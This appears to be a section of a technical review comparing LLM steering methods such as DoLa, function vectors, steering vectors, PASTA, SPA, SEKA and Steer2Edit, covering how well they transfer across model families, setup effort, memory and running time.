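Only the first Llama, from the one family in the original study, gained clearly on both tests. The comparison even favours DoLa, because Da Silva and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and probability thresholds for each model and reported DoLa's best result. Qwen 2 7B's loss on TruthfulQA is uncertain, because their appendix gives its unsteered score as 35.5%, which would make the loss a gain of about two points.

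Part of DoLa's original success came from a scoring error. Its developers added up the scores of an answer's tokens without first converting them into probabilities with a softmax. The scores were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and in TruthfulQA the longest answer is often correct. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the effect without DoLa by shifting a model's ordinary logits to make them all positive, then adding 20 to each. A softmax would have cancelled out these changes, but without one they raised Llama 7B's score on a second TruthfulQA measure from 41% to 62%, the same as DoLa's score under the faulty method. DoLa scored 52% when scored correctly, so it still improved this model's result.

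To explain the failures, Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. As in the case where both early probabilities are 0.1%, the comparison then gives almost no information. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually, which does not seem to happen in these models.

DoLa acts on the output, but it depends on how predictions develop between the layers of a particular model. SPA and context-aware decoding compare only the final logits of two runs, so DoLa's failure is weak evidence that they would fail too.

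### Function vectors on 36 models

A function vector is supposed to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To make one for antonyms, the software runs the model on many prompts that each contain ten pairs of opposites, and averages the output of every head. It then tests which heads matter by inserting their averages into prompts with mismatched pairs and measuring how far the correct answer recovers. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the top heads:

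$$h' = h + \lambda \sum_{k \in A} \bar{a}_k$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at one layer, $A$ is the set of selected heads, $\bar{a}_k$ is the average output of head $k$, and λ is the strength. If the method works, the model will give the antonym of a new word without any examples.

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared accuracy with a function vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples and no steering. They also tested task vectors, which replace the whole hidden state at one layer with one taken from a prompt with examples and so don't require selecting heads. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

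| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Tuning helped considerably, but about a quarter of the combinations remained below half the five-example accuracy. The tuned figures are also optimistic. In a model with 32 layers, the search covered 2,048 settings of layer, strength and number of heads. Da Silva and colleagues reported the best result on a test set of only 50 word pairs, so some of the best results were probably partly due to luck.

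Settings did not transfer partly because models needed different numbers of heads. GPT-J, a model from the original study, came close to its best score on capital cities with two of its 448 heads. Mistral-7B-v0.3 needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect on the same task, and its score kept rising until the vector contained 512, half of the model's heads. Translation from English generally worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with fewer. The assumption that a handful of heads carries out a task therefore holds in some models but not others.

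The method for selecting heads also mattered more outside GPT-J. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the usual causal test with a measure based on average attention patterns. On GPT-J, the new measure selected four to seven of the ten heads chosen by the causal test, and the results were the same. On Gemma-2-2B, the two selections overlapped little, as the causal test tended to select heads in layers 12 to 15 and the new measure heads in layers 6 to 9. Neither selection was consistently better. For antonyms, the best vector on Gemma used heads chosen by the causal test but combined their outputs with the new method. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 57% and 76% for vectors that used one method both to select heads and to combine their outputs.

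Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' designs, including the number of layers, the number of heads and the type of attention, but found no pattern. They also suspected the second training stage, in which many recent models learn from higher-quality text. But in OLMo, the sudden rise in answer probabilities that undermines DoLa appeared early in the first stage. Differences in training data remain a possible explanation, but the researchers had no controlled experiment to test it.

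This study included neither PASTA nor SPA, but its clearest lesson for both is that success on a few early models is weak evidence about other families. PASTA's large gains in 2023 came from LLaMA-7B, where DoLa also did well, and GPT-J, where function vectors also did well.

### Behaviours that are hard to steer in both models

An earlier study is more encouraging. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about personality or attitudes. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two answers, and they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at one layer.

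Tan and colleagues applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other. They defined steerability as the slope of this difference against strength. If the difference rises by 2 for each unit of strength, steerability is 2. If it falls, the vector is steering the model away from the desired answer.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen. The rank correlation was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 when extra instructions encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. One model's ranking accounts for about 59% of the variation in the other's with the original prompts, and about 35% with the extra instructions.

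This does not contradict the later results on 36 models. Two models' rankings can correlate highly even if steering works much worse overall in one of them, and two models are too few to show how much families differ. Tan and colleagues also computed new vectors for each model and searched again for the best layer, which was layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. Only a rough idea of which behaviours to attempt carried over.

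Even in a single model, the vectors pushed the output the wrong way for nearly half of the inputs in several datasets. Some of the variation between inputs depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B. Balancing the two options in the data used to compute the vector did not remove the problem.

### Predicting an unreliable vector

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs of unreliable steering in the data used to compute a vector, using 36 similar datasets and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Each pair of answers gives a difference between hidden states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The more their directions vary, the more they cancel out and the less well the average represents them.

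The more the individual differences cancel, the shorter their average, the steering vector, is relative to them. The differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and less than 0.25 in the hardest, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

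Both higher agreement in direction and clearer separation between the hidden states for the two answers along the steering direction were associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs pushed the wrong way. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Rewriting the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same datasets. He concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction in the model, so adding any fixed vector is too simple an edit. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. Someone moving a steering vector to a new model could still measure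 the agreement there before tuning.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how strongly a model's behaviour reacts to small changes in the steering vector in different directions. Keeping only the part of an ordinary steering vector that lay along the most sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of three models, four tasks and three layers. Across combinations, 53% to 100% of cases went the wrong way. A small error in these directions could therefore do disproportionate harm when someone estimates a vector from limited data or transfers it from another model.

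Direct transfer has worked best between closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes exchanging vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning within groups of models that had the same width and depth, such as the base, instruction-trained and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In most exchanges, the transferred vectors gave the receiving model a noticeable part of the gain it got from its own vectors.

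Moving a steering vector between models with different hidden states requires a mapping from one model's states to the other's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a learned mapping. Vectors that made a model answer in a particular language still worked after transfer for some languages but not others. Vectors for following format instructions, which are closer to PASTA's uses, transferred less well.

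### How much of this applies to head edits

The evidence on steering vectors applies most directly to head-output steering, because that method also adds fixed vectors and can fail in the same way if a behaviour has no consistent direction. Restricting the edit to a few heads may make the vector cleaner, but it can't make a fixed vector suit inputs that need different corrections. Braun expects his findings to extend to function vectors and other methods that add a constant, but did not test this.

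PASTA multiplies attention weights and adds no direction of its own, so disagreement between training examples cannot cancel its edit. Its weak point is the list of heads to edit, so the results on function vectors are more relevant to it than those of Tan and colleagues. If a new model spreads a function over hundreds of heads, a short list will miss most of the function, and a long one will make the edit stronger and bring back the risk of oversteering.

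SpotLight and InstaBoost avoid this problem because they edit every head. SpotLight's target share of attention also has the same meaning in every model, and Venkateswaran and Contractor used one target successfully across seven models. The settings of an attention edit can therefore be easier to carry over than SPA's ω, even though the edit works inside the model.

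## Setup work, access and running cost

Both methods require a user to repeat part of the setup for each new model. PASTA needs a new search for heads and code that can edit the model's attention, while SPA needs a suitable mask token and a new strength value. PASTA takes more work to set up, but published timings conflict on which method runs faster.

### Porting PASTA

Tian and Zhang limited their comparison to three older models because porting PASTA's code to others took "significant effort". But the work is manageable, since Li and colleagues ran PASTA on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and Kang and Kim ran it on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

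To port PASTA to another model, a developer has to find where the model's code computes attention, convert the marked text into token positions, and edit the right heads. The edit can be as simple as adding $\ln \alpha$ to the attention scores of the unmarked tokens, which is about −4.6 for PASTA's usual α of 0.01. If the code already adds a mask to the scores to hide later positions, the −4.6 can go in that mask, as long as the mask can differ between heads.

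PASTA edits attention weights, which belong to query heads, so using it with a method that selects key heads, such as SEKA, requires converting key heads to query heads if the model uses grouped-query attention. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads in each layer, so each key head serves four query heads. Counting from zero, key head 2 corresponds to query heads 8 to 11. A mistake in this conversion would steer the wrong heads without stopping the program.

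### Over a million runs per task

PASTA's search tests every head separately on every example. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so with the 1,000 examples per task that Zhang and colleagues used, the count is

$$1{,}000 \times 32 \times 32 = 1{,}024{,}000$$

runs for one task and about 4.1 million for four. On CounterFact, each run needs only one pass through the model, because the score compares the probabilities of the next token. On pronoun changing, the model writes a whole biography and needs a pass for every token. At 100 tokens per answer, that task alone takes over 100 million passes, though most of them process only one new token.

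Li and colleagues report that PASTA's search takes about two hours, while SEKA chooses heads in one to two minutes. SEKA is faster mainly because it measures the heads without editing them. One pass through the model produces the keys of every head, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of heads. Each of SEKA's synthetic examples contains two texts in three versions each, so 100 examples require only 600 short runs.

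It is less clear how PASTA's search fits into two hours. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 query heads, so a search with 1,000 examples would need 160 runs per second to finish even one task in that time. Large batches of short CounterFact prompts might reach that speed, but generating biographies that fast is much less plausible. Li and colleagues do not report how many examples they used, and a smaller number would explain the figure. With ten examples, for instance, a model with 1,024 heads would need 10,240 runs per task, which would take about two hours at 0.7 seconds each without batching. The two-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how long the original procedure takes.

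SEKA's one to two minutes also exclude tuning. Li and colleagues tuned four settings, using 500 validation examples for both CounterFact and Bias in Bios. In a separate sensitivity test, they tried five to eight values of each setting, one setting at a time. Testing every combination of those values would take 1,200 trials, or 600,000 runs with 500 examples per trial. A practical search can be much smaller, especially if results from the same model family are available. On CounterFact, the best threshold for selecting heads was between 0.10 and 0.13 for all three Qwen3 models, but 0.5 or 0.6 for the two Gemma 3 models. The AdaSEKA variant has only two settings to tune.

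### Preparing a logit method

SPA requires no search for heads, and Tian and Zhang offer it as a software package for models in the Hugging Face library. The user has to choose a mask token and tune ω, which is a far smaller task than PASTA's full search. The best values of ω on subsets of HumanEval were all multiples of 0.05 from 1.00 to 1.65. Testing all 14 of these on a fifth of the benchmark means generating about 460 programs. Tian and Zhang report that an unsteered answer takes 7.7 seconds and a steered one 60% longer, so the test would take about an hour and a half if the programs ran one after another. Since Pass@1 rises to a single peak and then falls, a user could test fewer values.

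SWAI needs labelled text instead. Building its table means splitting the text into tokens and counting them, without running the model. The main work is collecting texts that differ in the desired quality, such as reading level.

### What a service has to provide

PASTA changes attention weights while the model runs, so in practice the user must control the software that runs it. Logit methods can work through a commercial service if it returns enough information about the next token. Log probabilities are enough, because they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token in the vocabulary.

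SPA needs each token's value in both runs, so a list of only the most likely tokens is a problem. In the Garnett example, "baseball" might be near the top of the list with the full prompt but missing from it when the new fact is masked. SPA then can't calculate the difference, and this is most likely for the tokens that depend most on the marked text. DExperts avoided the problem on GPT-3 because its two small models ran on the researchers' own computers and provided complete logits.

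SPA also replaces input vectors, which isn't possible through a service that accepts only text. The user could delete the marked passage or substitute other text, as the context-aware methods do, but this changes the correction. The software has to choose each token itself, so it needs two requests per token. A 500-token answer would take 1,000 requests, each containing the prompt and the answer so far. SWAI needs only one request per token, and it edits only the 100 most likely tokens anyway.

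### Why FlashAttention gets in the way

Standard attention code computes a full table of scores, turns it into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to combine the values. FlashAttention avoids storing this table by processing the keys in blocks. For each query, it keeps two running totals and divides one by the other at the end:

$$N = \sum_j e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad D = \sum_j e^{s_j}, \qquad \text{output} = \frac{N}{D}$$

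where $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value vector. (The actual routine also subtracts the largest score so far, which prevents very large numbers.) It discards the scores of each block after adding them to the totals. A complete set of attention weights never exists in memory, so PASTA has nothing to rescale.

Li and colleagues therefore describe PASTA as incompatible with FlashAttention. This is true of the standard routines, but a modified routine could get exactly PASTA's result by adding $\ln \alpha$ to the scores of unmarked tokens within each block. SEKA needs no modified routine because it changes the keys before attention begins. The same is true of DIRECTER, Kang and Kim's method, which multiplies the instruction's stored keys.

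The full table takes up a lot of memory when prompts are long. Li and colleagues found that PASTA raised Qwen3-8B's peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 GB on prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, at a batch size of 10. The table's size explains this increase. Each head's table has $4{,}362^2$, or about 19 million, entries, so one layer with 32 query heads and ten prompts needs 12.2 GB at two bytes per entry. Storing both the scores and the weights would take about 24 GB, close to the measured increase. The software can reuse this space for the next layer. Because the table grows with the square of the prompt length, it would be more than 100 times smaller for prompts of 400 tokens.

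### Two sets of timings

The table gives the average time per task in seconds. The first column comes from Tian and Zhang and the second from Li and colleagues.

| Method | Programming tasks | Questions with 30 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 7.7 | 0.55 |
| PASTA | 48.8 | 1.58 |
| SPA | 9.8 | 5.87 |
| SEKA | not tested | 0.58 |
| AdaSEKA | not tested | 0.82 |

In the first comparison, PASTA took 6.3 times as long as the unsteered model and SPA took 1.27 times as long. In the second, PASTA took 2.9 times as long as the unsteered model and SPA took 10.7 times as long.

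PASTA's 48.8 seconds per task include a share of the time spent on profiling, so they overstate how long each task would take in continued use. PASTA added 41 seconds per task, which comes to 1.9 hours in total if Tian and Zhang divided the profiling time among HumanEval's 164 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the same 1.9 hours would add less than a second to each. A full search on programming tasks would take much longer, since generating 1,024,000 programs at 7.7 seconds each takes 91 days on one machine. The published figure must therefore come from a smaller search, easier tasks or a great deal of parallel processing.

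The comparison seems to include a large setup time for PASTA and almost none for SPA, although Tian and Zhang say they added SPA's tuning time in the same way. The 9.8 seconds is almost exactly 1.27 times 7.7, and 1.27 is also the slowdown they report for generation alone. An hour and a half of tuning, spread over 164 tasks, would add about 35 seconds to each.

### How gating lowers SPA's cost

In the first comparison, SPA adds little time on average because it is used only after a program fails its tests. Running the tests took about 0.1 seconds. Tian and Zhang report that each use of SPA adds 60% to the time, so the expected extra time in the table is 60% times the share of HumanEval tasks that the unsteered model failed. The generation speeds they report closely match this estimate.

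| Model | HumanEval tasks failed (%) | Expected extra time (%) | Measured extra time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 350M | 85 | 51 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 34 | 20 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 66 | 40 | 37 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 32 | 19 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 18 | 11 | 15 |

The better a model is, the less SPA slows it down. Without tests, SPA would have to run on every task, raising the average time from 9.8 to about 12.3 seconds.

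The 60% increase is surprisingly small. SPA runs the model twice for each token, and Tian and Zhang do these runs one after the other, which should roughly double the time. If the first attempt fails, the user has also already waited for one complete program. If each run takes equally long, a failed task should take about three times as long as an ordinary one. Tian and Zhang don't explain why the increase is so much smaller.

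DIRECTER also skips unnecessary runs, but it decides at each token whether to make one, so it doesn't need tests. Kang and Kim found that DIRECTER took about 20% longer per token than the unsteered model and was more than twice as fast as SpotLight. If a steered run takes as long as an ordinary one, DIRECTER makes at most one extra run for every five tokens on average. It also has to rank the layers once for each prompt, which takes a larger share of the time when answers are short. Kang and Kim left PASTA out of these timings because of the work its profiling requires.

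### Batching and long prompts

Li and colleagues ran SPA without gating on long prompts with short answers. SPA's second run of the model, on the masked prompt, explains a slowdown of about two times, not ten. Li and colleagues attribute SPA's slowness to its lack of support for batches. A graphics processor can read the model's weights from memory once for a batch of ten prompts, but SPA has to process each prompt separately. Long prompts may also slow SPA greatly if its code reprocesses the whole masked prompt for every new token instead of storing its keys and values.

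Better software could remove much of this disadvantage. Tian and Zhang point out that SPA's two runs are independent and could happen in parallel, using more memory. The original and masked prompts have the same length, so they would fit easily into a batch of two and share one copy of the model's weights.

SPA used 0.99 GB of additional memory for a single prompt in the tests by Li and colleagues. It stores a second set of keys and values, which takes about 0.64 GB for Qwen3-8B and a prompt of 4,362 tokens. Tian and Zhang's estimate of about 390 MB omits this set and overstates the memory for logits, because it multiplies the size of the vocabulary by the length of the hidden state. A set of logits has only one number per token in the vocabulary, so it takes 100 KB with their vocabulary of 50,000 and two bytes per number. PASTA would need about 2.3 GB for one prompt if its memory use grows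 in proportion to the batch size.

Whether PASTA or SPA takes less time depends on the workload. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, PASTA saves 4.3 seconds per prompt compared with SPA, so it makes up for a two-hour search for heads after about 1,700 prompts, not counting the time to tune SPA. For a few hundred programming tasks with tests, SPA probably takes less time, since it runs only on failures and needs no search for heads. SEKA added only 0.03 seconds per prompt and 0.03 GB of memory, so it needs fewer resources to run than PASTA or SPA. AdaSEKA added 0.27 seconds per prompt and, at a batch size of 10, 15.6 GB of memory.

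### Building the edit into the weights

A permanent change to the weights avoids the extra computation that steering adds during decoding. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to derive such a change from the same kind of vector used in decoding-time steering. The model generates answers, and a classifier separates those that show the desired behaviour from those that don't. For every attention block and feed-forward block, the steering vector $v$ is the difference between the block's average outputs in the two groups.

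The method then edits individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Each of these components multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the hidden state. If $\mu$ is the component's average input, the cosine similarity between $v$ and $W\mu$, written $g$, measures whether the component usually pushes towards the behaviour or away from it. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat v\, \hat k^\top, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}$$

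$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where ρ controls the overall size of the edit and α controls how many components it leaves alone. (This α is again unrelated to PASTA's.) With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with a $g$ of 0.5 gets a λ of 1.5, one with −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with 0.1 stays unchanged.

The edited matrix multiplies the part of the component's output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda/\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens what the component already contributes, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input.

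Sun and colleagues compared the method with three ways of steering hidden states or block outputs, using two models for each of three aims. When performance on other tasks was equal, the method beat the strongest of the three by an average of 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. One steering method did about as well on refusals with Mistral-7B. The edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, which supports the case for selective head editing. The edits for shorter reasoning were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers.

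A model edited with Steer2Edit runs at the same speed as the original and works with standard software, including FlashAttention. Setup requires generating and classifying answers, recording activations, and searching for good values of three settings. Steer2Edit saves little running time compared with methods that add fixed vectors, since adding one vector per layer takes very little computation. It saves much more compared with PASTA or SPA, but it can't replace them because its edits stay the same while the passage a user wants to emphasise changes from prompt to prompt.
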